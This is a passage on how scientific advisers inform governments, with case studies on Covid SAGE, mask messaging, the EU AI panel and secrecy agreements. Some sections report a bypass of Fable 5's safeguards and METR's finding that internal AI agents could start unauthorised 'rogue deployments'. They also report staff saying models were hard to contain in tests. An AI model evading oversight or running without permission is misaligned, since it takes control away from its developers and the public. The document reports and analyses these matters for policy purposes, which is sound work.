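*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest survey. In June and July 2024, the researchers invited nearly 100,000 people who had recently written papers on AI and received 4,260 usable responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk, meaning a catastrophic or irreversible harm such as human extinction. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6 percent), misuse (9.9 percent)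 and misinformation (8.8 percent).

The 3 percent figure is easy to misuse. The researchers counted worries about "alignment and control" separately, at 4 percent, along with smaller categories for advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment. Together, the five categories total at most 12 percent, because one answer could count in up to three of them. The sample also has problems. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent includes everyone who started the survey, but only about 4 percent of those invited gave usable responses. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, and the survey was only in English.

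In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 percent in most versions of the question and 10 percent in one. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for a probability treats researchers as if they could see the future, and that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 experts, found that 77 percent thought technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks. In a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 77 percent put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of directly pursuing human-level AI.

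| What the survey asked | Respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The one thing that worries them most about AI | 4,260 | 3.4% named existential risk |
| The probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | 2,778 | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| Whether technical researchers should be concerned with catastrophic risks | 111 | 77% agreed |

These results are compatible. A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction, think that risk deserves serious work, and still name misinformation as the main worry because it is already happening. An adviser who quotes only the 3 percent or only the 77 percent makes the field sound either indifferent to catastrophe or preoccupied with it.

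Advisers and other researchers give malicious use fairly similar priority, but they differ more on losing control of AI. But the large survey was done two years before the agents broke into Hugging Face, and its respondents might answer differently now. The majority could also be wrong, since most people who write AI papers don't study loss of control. An adviser in the minority could say, "I worry about this more than most AI researchers did in 2024, and these are my reasons." Legislators could then judge the reasons without assuming that most researchers share the adviser's view.

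### A panel picked for its dissent

A government can make the opposite mistake by consulting only dissenters. In 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five authors to review the science of climate change: John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer. All five were known for disputing mainstream conclusions about how serious climate change is. They started in April and had a draft by the end of May. The Department of Energy published their report on 29 July, the day the Environmental Protection Agency proposed to repeal its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The agency cited the five authors' work to support its proposal.

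More than 85 scientists wrote a rebuttal of over 400 pages. In September the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published their own review and concluded that the evidence of harm was beyond scientific dispute.

The Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists had sued in August under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. Besides balanced membership, the act requires the government to file a charter for an advisory committee, announce its meetings, open them to the public, keep minutes and make its working papers available. It also requires safeguards against inappropriate influence by the official who appoints the members. The five authors had worked in private. The department argued that the act didn't apply because the group had only exchanged facts and information with officials. It dissolved the group in September.

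On 30 January 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts, William Young, ruled that the department had broken the law. The suit had also made the group's internal emails public. But the ruling came six months after the report, long after the public comment period had closed. The Environmental Protection Agency completed the repeal in February, relying on its reading of the Clean Air Act instead of the five authors' report.

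Curry and the others were entitled to a hearing, and their report could have been useful alongside a conventional assessment if it had been labelled as the case against the mainstream view. The mistake was to appoint no one who would challenge them and then use their report to support a decision. A minister could do the same with AI by appointing five researchers who regard loss of control as science fiction, or five who have signed letters demanding a pause. The act would cover such a group if it advised a US federal agency collectively, but not if an official phoned each member separately. Researchers invited to join a panel should ask who else is on it. If everyone holds the same minority view, they should insist that the report say so on its first page, or decline to join.

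### Writing up a minority view

A panel doesn't need elaborate rules to report disagreement well. The IPCC's test of significant scientific or technical support is a reasonable way to decide which views qualify. After that, the panel could follow six steps:

1. Before any discussion, each member writes down an estimate and the main reason for it, so that nobody drifts towards the first confident speaker.
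2. The chair works out what members disagree about. If they agree on the facts but differ over how bad each kind of mistake would be, the panel leaves that choice to the minister.
3. The minority writes its own paragraph and the majority replies at the same length. Each side checks that the other has described its view fairly.
4. The panel prints both paragraphs next to the finding, and mentions the disagreement in the summary. It gives the number of members on each side, and their names if they consent.
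5. The panel reports how common each view is among other specialists, or admits that nobody has asked them.
6. Both sides say what evidence would change their minds and when it could be available.

Suppose the ministry that consulted Joan Petrie asks seven experts how often Marlow's filter would fail against professional hackers. Five say it would let through 1 to 5 percent of attempts, and two think the figure could be 30 percent. If they wrote only what all seven accepted, they would report 1 to 5 percent. They could instead write:

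> Five of the seven members expect the filter to let through 1 to 5 percent of professional attacks, because it blocked all 200 attacks in Petrie's test and Marlow can update it within days. The other two think the rate could reach 30 percent, because professionals invent new techniques and the test included none. We know of no survey of other specialists on this question. Both groups would accept the result of a four-week trial by professional hackers, which the ministry could complete by March.

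The minister now knows that most of the panel would prepare for up to 500 successful attacks in every 10,000 attempts, while two members would prepare for as many as 3,000. The minister can use this to decide whether to wait for the trial.

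## Advising in an emergency

The panel that Joan Petrie's ministry consulted could ask for a four-week trial because the ministry could wait until March. A minister who has to decide by Friday faces the evidence dilemma without time for such a trial. The harm may grow every day, and the usual checks on an adviser's work, such as outside review and a second test, can only come after the minister has acted. Even careful advisers will make more mistakes than usual, and the damage depends largely on how quickly somebody can find and correct them. Britain's pandemic advice is the best-documented example.

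### How SAGE worked

The UK government's chief scientific adviser convenes the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) for each emergency, so it has no permanent membership. It first met about Covid-19 on 22 January 2020, under Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, and Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer. Specialist groups, including one of epidemic modellers and one of behavioural scientists, supplied papers. SAGE agreed a common position on the papers, and Vallance and Whitty took it to ministers.

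SAGE's minutes of 16 March put the doubling time of UK cases at five to six days. A week later, the minutes put the doubling time of the number of patients in intensive care at three to four days. If infections double every *T* days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2^(7/*T*), which is about 2.4 if *T* is 5.5 days, the middle of the first range, and 4 if *T* is 3.5, the middle of the second. By overestimating the doubling time, the advisers had also underestimated how much infections would grow while they waited for better data.

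Britain locked down on 23 March 2020. The official Covid-19 Inquiry later concluded that delay had led to about 23,000 avoidable deaths in the first wave, according to Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 2 Report finds "inexcusable" mistakes* (2025). The number matches an estimate by Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London (2021). Their model put first-wave deaths in England at 48,600, and at 25,600 if lockdown had come a week earlier. The second figure had an interval of 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown might have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 people.

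The advisers were partly responsible for the delay. Until mid-March the plan was to use limited restrictions to produce a manageable wave over the summer. Vallance has since said that the scientists were "wrong" to think they could control the epidemic so precisely, according to the BBC.

### Imperial's Report 9

On 16 March Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial published *Report 9*, which simulated the epidemic in Britain and the United States. They assumed that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others, that 0.9 percent of infected people would die, and that 4.4 percent would need a hospital bed. Of those needing a bed, they assumed 30 percent would need critical care.

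| Strategy | What it involved | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | No measures, and no change in people's behaviour | 510,000 |
| **Mitigation** | Isolating cases, quarantining their households, distancing for the over-70s | About 250,000 |
| **Suppression** | Distancing for everyone, school closures, isolation and quarantine, on and off until a vaccine arrived | 5,600 to 48,000 over two years |

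Most people remember the first row, which assumed no control measures, although Ferguson and colleagues called that scenario unlikely. The second row, mitigation, mattered more because it was close to what the government was planning. They found that under mitigation, patients would need at least eight times as many critical care beds as hospitals could provide, even with surge capacity. They concluded that suppression was the only viable strategy.

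They also explained that they had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days, after data from Italy and Britain doubled their estimate of the demand for critical care and the health service gave firmer figures on how many beds it could add. Readers could therefore check whether the case against mitigation depended on the new estimate. It didn't, because even at half the demand, hospitals would have needed about four times the beds they had.

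Outsiders couldn't check the calculations at first. Ferguson admitted that the code was "thousands of lines of undocumented C", written more than 13 years earlier to model influenza. Imperial released a tidied version in late April, and by early June the Cambridge researcher Stephen Eglen had reproduced the main results. Wouter Edeling and colleagues (2021) later varied the model's inputs and found that 19 of its 940 parameters accounted for most of the uncertainty in its predictions. Three of them, including how well social distancing worked, could account for up to two-thirds of the variation, which would have been valuable to know in March.

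On 25 March Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths were unlikely to exceed 20,000 with the lockdown in place. Critics called this a retreat from his earlier figure of 510,000, but that figure assumed no lockdown. The new forecast was still too low, since hospital deaths passed 20,000 a month later.

### Secret minutes and "following the science"

Imperial published Report 9, but the government kept SAGE's minutes secret, so a single model seemed to have changed the country's policy overnight. Vallance defended withholding the members' names, saying this protected them from lobbying and threats. In April *The Guardian* revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's chief adviser, had attended meetings. The government published a list of participants on 4 May and the first minutes on 29 May, more than four months after the first meeting.

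A parliamentary committee called the early delays "regrettable" (quoted in Lowry, 2021) but welcomed the regular publication that followed. By the end of April 2021 the government had released 684 papers and minutes, according to the UK Government's *Government response to Science and Technology Committee report*. A later parliamentary report, quoted by Plawiuk (2021), recommended publishing the co-chairs' advice within 24 hours of their giving it or of the policy decision, whichever came later, and minutes and papers within 48 hours of each meeting. This was meant to let other scientists challenge the advice quickly and to guard against groupthink.

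Ministers repeatedly told the public that they were "following the science". The Inquiry's summary, reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), concludes that the slogan misleadingly implied that decisions rested solely on SAGE's advice. The government's economic and social advice was much less open, which strengthened that impression. The Inquiry thinks this may have contributed to the threats and abuse that some experts suffered.

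One submission published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) defends SAGE by arguing that its job was to advise, while elected politicians had to balance competing considerations. The submission calls the slogan "following the science" unhelpful to the extent that it hid this distinction. This is a fair defence, but advisers can also help make the distinction clear. When a minister credits a decision to "the science", the adviser standing alongside can say which part of it came from SAGE.

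### What the Covid-19 Inquiry recommended

The Inquiry's first report, in July 2024, found that Britain had planned for an influenza pandemic and relied too heavily on a single worst-case scenario. It also found that advisers had lacked the freedom to dissent, that groupthink had often undermined their advice, and that ministers hadn't challenged that advice enough. Its ten recommendations included regular "red teams", outsiders who try to find the flaws in official plans and advice. Hallett considered an independent statutory body on preparedness the most important of the ten, but ministers sidestepped that proposal in January 2025 (Markson, 2025, *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*).

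The second report, Hallett's *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), covers decisions from January 2020 to February 2022. It praises SAGE for producing high-quality advice at great speed, but finds that ministers never gave the scientists clear objectives. A modeller can't say which restrictions are enough without knowing whether the aim is to keep hospitals working or to minimise deaths. According to a summary reposted by East Devon Watch, there was also little evidence that substantive economic modelling reached decision-makers in any of the four nations, which made it hard for them to weigh one harm against another. Another excerpt reposted there recommends that planners consider several scenarios, and the short and long term in parallel.

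Four of the second report's 19 recommendations bear directly on scientific advisers. The UK Government (2026) replied to them in March:

| The Inquiry's recommendation | The government's reply |
|---|---|
| Invite representatives of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland to SAGE from the outset | Done. Their chief scientific advisers will observe from the start |
| Keep a register of willing experts and refresh it through open calls | A register exists, and officials will improve selection in 2026 and "explore" open calls |
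| Publish advice and minutes at the earliest opportunity, with limited exceptions | Officials will publish papers and minutes "as and when appropriate" |
| Give advisers standard terms, pay for time away from their jobs, and security advice | Support exists already, and officials will revise the terms by 2027 |

The third reply is the weakest. The Inquiry had already allowed exceptions for commercial confidentiality, personal safety, national security and legal advice. The government added a much broader one, for cases where publishing advice "could drive unintended or harmful outcomes". It would also consider public opinion when deciding whether to publish. A government could use that exception to withhold almost any awkward finding by claiming that people would react badly to it.

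### Masks

American officials acted on a similar theory early in the pandemic. On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks, which he wrote were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus". In the same message, he warned that health workers might run out of them. Readers wondered why health workers would need masks if masks didn't work. On 8 March Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, said on television that there was no reason to walk around wearing a mask.

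The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended cloth face coverings on 3 April. In June Fauci explained that officials had been concerned about the shortage of medical masks, and that the evidence had changed as scientists learned how often people without symptoms spread the virus. On 6 April the World Health Organization was still warning that masks could give healthy people a false sense of security and divert supplies from health workers. On 5 June it advised governments to encourage masks where the virus was spreading widely and people couldn't keep their distance.

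The case for putting the message this way is stronger than critics usually admit. A mask protects a nurse who treats infected patients far more than it protects a shopper, so a run on masks could have led to more deaths. Many people hear only the headline, so even "masks may help a little, but please don't buy them" might have emptied the shelves the same day. An adviser who knows this and still insists on the full truth shares some responsibility for any shortage that follows.

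But the argument relies on predicting how people will behave, and advisers may know less about that than about the virus. Eleni Mantzari, James Rubin and Theresa Marteau (2020) found little evidence that protective measures such as masks make people careless about other precautions. Hallett's second report similarly criticises the British idea that people would soon tire of restrictions ("behavioural fatigue"), which it says had no grounding in behavioural science. Officials also had the honest option of saying that masks might help, asking people to leave the medical ones for hospitals, and showing them how to make their own, which is roughly what they did in April.

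Nobody has isolated how the reversal on masks affected trust, but related evidence is mostly unfavourable. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down scientific uncertainty could win support at first, but later reversals could weaken that gain or reduce trust. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) tested vaccine messages on about 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust without making people more willing to take the vaccine.

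In a 2022 survey of Americans, Gillian SteelFisher and colleagues (2023) found that people with little trust in public health agencies mainly blamed political influence and inconsistent recommendations. Respondents might have given those reasons even without the mask episode, since agencies changed their advice on many subjects.

The vaccine experiment shows that candour can have drawbacks, which an adviser has to accept. Misleading people to keep them calm can harm advisers too, as the trial of Italian experts after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake suggests. An adviser who wants to prevent a shortage should say so and ask the minister to ration supplies. The minister can then take responsibility for rationing, and the public can still rely on what the adviser says about the evidence.

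### The EU panel's qualified alert

Of the expert bodies on AI, the EU's scientific panel has the clearest emergency procedure. Under the AI Act, the panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model meets the conditions for being classified as a systemic risk. The alert must include the facts, the panel's reasons, and a contact at the company that provides the model. The panel needs a simple majority to send an alert, which is 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.

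Members can start preparing an alert at any time. Once the panel has voted, it sends the alert through a secure interface, which the European Commission must design so that the panel can later correct, change or withdraw the alert. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks the panel for more evidence, the alert isn't complete until that evidence arrives. The office can close the matter or, after informing the board of member states, demand information, evaluate the model, or ask the provider to restrict or withdraw the model.

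The power to correct or withdraw an alert is the best part of this design, because it lets members raise a concern early without having to defend it forever. But the procedure may be too slow. If members first need documents from a developer, a third of the panel has to back the request, and the office can take two weeks to process it before the developer starts looking. Deciding on an alert that depends on such documents could easily take a month or more.

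Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* that, in July 2025, the Commission planned to rely on alerts from a panel of scientific advisers to monitor models until its full powers began in August 2026. But it didn't appoint the panel's members until June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for ten of the twelve months before August 2026.

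On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models. It also discussed whether people can still monitor what models are doing, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. The European Commission lists these subjects on the panel's page but doesn't give any conclusions or say whether members considered an alert. Even a short statement, such as "we discussed an alert and decided that we lacked the evidence", would have helped national authorities know what to look for.

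### The Fable 5 directive

The most dramatic emergency decision about AI so far involved no such procedure. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of trusted organisations, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests. Researchers at Amazon, a major Anthropic investor, then found a way around the safeguards.

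Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026) that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described the finding to the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on 11 June. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models. Officials heard from at least five other companies, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

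The next day officials called Anthropic at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take the models down, a source at the company told Axios. An administration official said officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade it. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone.

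According to a copy described in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), the letter warned that military intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia might obtain the models. It gave no reason to think the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government didn't publish the letter, and the public could read it only after Bloomberg obtained a copy. An essay for the *Harvard Law Review* calls it a secret letter issued without warning.

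The only technical assessment that outsiders can identify is Amazon's. Anthropic showed it to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions software defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that many weaker models found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

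Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and Moussouris saw the report because Anthropic chose to share it. But anyone with access to the other models could repeat the test, so the result is better evidence than the government's unpublished reasons.

Officials may have had other reasons for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency had wanted emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, after Anthropic extended Mythos access to about 50 more organisations than the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic hadn't taken the Amazon finding seriously and could have avoided the order by pausing access. If officials were mainly worried about who had Mythos 5, arguing over a test of Fable 5's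 safeguards would not have addressed their concern.

Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked for the technical evaluations behind the order, the names of the bodies that had prepared them, and the criteria for lifting the order. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities.

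In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, defended the decision at a congressional hearing covered by S&P Global (2026). "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Asked whether the bureau had done that evaluation itself, Kessler said the job belonged elsewhere in the department and cited the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He also confirmed that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order, and said the law didn't require them to.

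Anthropic says the center's testers examined both the original safeguards and a later version, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the government's experts thought well of the safeguards Fable 5 had when it was withdrawn. Publishing their assessment would show whether they formed that view before or after the order.

The reversal took 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. In a letter quoted in techpartner.news' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, and he reserved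 the right to reimpose the licence requirement. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that his public post cited the bureau's "evaluation of the diversion risks now presented" by the models.

Acting quickly was defensible. If the Amazon technique had unlocked the full abilities of Mythos 5, every hour would have mattered, and officials could reverse a pause but not a successful attack on a bank. They lacked a way to find out, within a day or two, whether the technique had unlocked those abilities.

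Anthropic has since proposed scoring such techniques, with Amazon, Microsoft and Google helping to draft the framework. The score would depend on how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort it needs, and how easily people could discover it. Applying the first criterion would have revealed the problem in June. Governments shouldn't leave the final version to the companies, because the score would help determine when their own products come off the market.

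### A procedure for hurried advice

An adviser can include the following five things even in a one-page note, and each would have made a difference in at least one of these cases.

A note giving emergency advice should state the date of the advice and the date of the data behind it. On 13 March 2020 SAGE, the British government's scientific advisory group for emergencies, recognised that the data reaching its modellers were five to seven days old, and that Britain was therefore further into the epidemic than the group had thought. If infections double every 3.5 days, week-old data show only a quarter of the current number.

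Advice should next include the assumption that matters most. Ferguson and colleagues did this well with their estimate of critical care demand. Officials advising on masks mentioned the risk of a shortage but left out their main assumption, that people would rush to buy masks if officials admitted that masks might help. In June the crucial assumption was that Fable 5 gave attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Jassy's remark about other companies' models should have prompted somebody to question it.

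The adviser should then say what result would change the advice. This is hard to do because the test might embarrass the adviser. For the Fable 5 order, the test was to give other models the same software and see whether they found the same flaws. Anthropic was already reporting such a result on the evening of 12 June.

A review date keeps an emergency measure from continuing merely because nobody ends it. England's lockdown regulations required ministers to review the restrictions at least every 21 days. Lutnick's letter applied "until further notice", so Anthropic had to negotiate an end to it without knowing when the government would review it. A date can also help whoever imposed the measure, since critics will tolerate a three-day restriction more readily than an open-ended one.

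Finally, the adviser should publish the basis for the advice as soon as possible. The 24-hour target that MPs proposed for SAGE is a good default, but some details, such as a working way around a model's safeguards, should wait until the developer has fixed the flaw. Officials could still have published who tested Fable 5, what the testers compared it with and what they concluded, and added the technique later.

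Suppose somebody finds a way round the filter on Marlow's model one Friday, and the ministry rings Petrie. The note might read:

> Friday 11 December, 6 p.m. An outside researcher has shown us a way round Marlow's filter. We repeated it once this afternoon, and the model found four flaws in a bank's software. Our main assumption, which we haven't tested yet, is that attackers couldn't find these flaws with other models. If older models find them too, we will withdraw this warning. We will send you the test results by noon on Sunday, whatever they show. We plan to publish this note on Monday, without the technique. I own shares in Fenwick, a competitor of Marlow.

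Petrie doesn't recommend taking the model down, because Petrie still has the shares and a takedown would help Fenwick. The minister can restrict the model until Sunday evening or wait for the results, and will know by Sunday lunchtime whether the choice was right.

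## When an employer or a government limits what an adviser may say

Joan Petrie could send the ministry a frank note because no contract or official prevented her. Many advisers are less free, because they have promised secrecy to the developer or government that showed them the evidence, or because they expect to lose a job, shares or an official post if they say something unwelcome. Secrecy is often reasonable, unlike most pressure of this kind, but a minister may not notice the difference, since in both cases the adviser says less than they know.

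### Confidential evidence

Developers won't show outsiders an unreleased model if competitors and attackers will learn the details. An adviser who refuses every confidentiality agreement will therefore have little to report, so the terms of these agreements matter a great deal.

The European Commission has members of the EU's scientific panel sign a declaration of confidentiality, and EU treaty law binds them to secrecy even after they leave. When the AI Office obtains documents from a developer at the panel's request, only the members working on that task may read them, normally a rapporteur and two contributors. They must first state in writing what they will use the documents for and how they will protect them. If 31 members, a bare majority, voted for an alert, 28 of them could be relying on three colleagues' account of the evidence. The public would see only the opinion, with the trade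 secrets removed.

The terms behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gave the assessors more freedom to publish. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, which takes no money from AI companies, test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose in the public report. The companies saw a draft of the public report a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it and "had no editorial control" (METR, 2026). METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against countermeasures.

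METR openly described the limits of the arrangement. It noted redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. Any company could also have left without announcement before approving the use of its information. This last term worries me most, because a company with bad results has the strongest reason to leave, and nobody outside can tell whether one did. The report is therefore much better evidence about the four companies it names than about the industry.

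Confidentiality also limits what evaluators can say in conversation. METR tells its staff not to comment on developers on the basis of non-public information, and to avoid blanket claims such as that no developer is close to a given ability. Staff refer to unreleased models by animal codenames, and METR warns them that even confirming a lack of access reveals information. Suppose a minister asks a METR researcher whether any developer has a model that could attack a power grid. The researcher can't confirm that one exists, and can't safely deny it even if they know of none. The best reply is "I can't comment on unreleased models", given every time so that nobody can infer anything from it. The minister should then ask someone with the authority to demand an answer.

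### The unnamed cryptographic weaknesses

The joint statement of 5 December 2026 is harder for outsiders to assess. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said the weaknesses they had found lay in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public, and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. They had consulted the US government closely on what to disclose and when. They withheld the algorithms, the methods, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

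There is a good argument for withholding the algorithm's name, which would tell attackers where to look. A company can often patch a software flaw before anyone publishes it, but a mathematical weakness remains until every bank, browser and government department has replaced the algorithm, which can take years. Defenders lose less from not knowing the name, because the advice is to move quickly to the post-quantum standards whichever algorithm is weak.

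Withholding the details had a downside, though. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes a week in which people online speculated that RSA or elliptic-curve encryption, two of the most widely used methods, had been broken, and that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The companies also used the statement to argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. They may be right, but they are the ones a slowdown would restrict, and legislators can't judge how urgent the question is without knowing how serious the weaknesses are.

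Outsiders had one other source, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reported that he had called the discovery new and valid two days before the joint statement. Whitehouse wouldn't name the algorithms either, and his agency had heard about the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. His confirmation adds some support to the companies' claims, but less than an independent rediscovery would. The agency also kept its 2030 deadline for moving the highest-priority systems, which suggests that its experts did not expect an attack soon.

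Anthropic had handled a separate discovery more openly a few weeks earlier. On 16 November it shared results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum standards, with a number of outside cryptographers. Their review, CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), was published on 30 November. It found that, against the current standards, the new attack would need vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. The attack's importance was theoretical. It meant that scaling up the standards would increase their security against quantum computers much more slowly than experts had believed. The reviewers recommended continuing the move to post-quantum cryptography, and anyone who disagreed could read the mathematics.

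A weakness in algorithms that people already use might justify more secrecy than that, but some checks would still be possible. According to Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a complete attack that runs in a few hours is extremely easy to verify, because anyone with the code can see whether it recovers secret keys. If the discoverers keep the code secret, a reviewer could still send them a public key and ask for the matching private one. A result that only makes an attack somewhat faster is harder to verify, because although a computer can check the proof, human experts still have to check that the theorem is the right one.

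Another possibility is a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a claim is true without revealing why. Google used one in March 2026 to support its estimates of the resources a quantum attack would need while keeping the attack's design secret, according to sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026). But the claim being proved has to be stated, so such a proof would probably have revealed which algorithm was weak.

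Anthropic and OpenAI could instead have given the details in confidence to a few members of CIRG, whose 21 cryptographers advise on how to disclose a break, and let them say publicly whether they agreed that the threat was not immediate. Keeping the method secret protects the public, but there is no such reason to hide who has checked the claim. If the US government objected to this arrangement, the companies could at least have said so and given a date for the next update.

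### Employees and former employees

A developer's employees usually know more about its systems than any outside evaluator, and they often have more to lose by speaking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. The agreement forbade them to reveal that it existed, and those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who later testified to the Senate, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85 percent of its wealth.

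Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, that it embarrassed him, and that the company had never carried it out. Piper then published corporate documents, signed by Altman, that gave the company such powers. Within a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce the promises.

The ban on mentioning the agreement was especially damaging to advice. A legislator would give less weight to a former employee's praise of a company, or silence about it, after learning that criticism could cost the employee millions of dollars. But the employee could not disclose the agreement in a declaration of interests without breaking it.

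In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter known as the "right to warn" letter. They argued that without effective government oversight of AI companies, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal. They asked companies to welcome open criticism, to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way for employees to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Their most contentious request was that companies not retaliate against employees who made confidential risk information public after other channels had failed.

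California adopted part of this in SB 53, whose protections took effect in January 2026. An employee who assesses or manages the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, including an incident in which a model evades its developer's control. Developers can't use a contract to prevent these reports. The largest developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and update the employee monthly on their response.

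SB 53 improves on the law as it stood in 2024 because it covers reports of some dangers that break no other law. But it protects a narrow group. An engineer with no safety duties has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of lawbreaking, and an outside evaluator like Petrie is not an employee. SB 53 also doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist. The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects public disclosure if official channels fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But the person must be reporting a breach of the law, and a frightening test result may not involve one.

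Employees' complaints in November 2026 show how much this matters. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that many staff at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that the models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal did not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back.

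The staff described models that already existed, and the companies replied mostly by saying what they might do next. Anthropic comes close to agreeing with its worried employees, since its remark implies that the danger begins before release. Still, a senator can't do much with either account. Nobody outside knows how many people "many" refers to, what the tests involved, or whether the most alarmed employees had seen the results. An employee covered by SB 53 could give the attorney general those details, and the attorney general could ask the company for its records. That would be more useful to a legislator than another anonymous interview.

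### The central-bank bargain

Government advisers face a different kind of pressure, because the person who dislikes their findings may also control their jobs. Central banks have the best-developed protection against this. In the United States, Congress sets the Federal Reserve's goals, chiefly maximum employment and stable prices, and lets the Fed set interest rates. Governors serve terms of up to 14 years, and the president can remove them only "for cause". In return, the Fed publishes its decisions and minutes, and its chair testifies to Congress twice a year.

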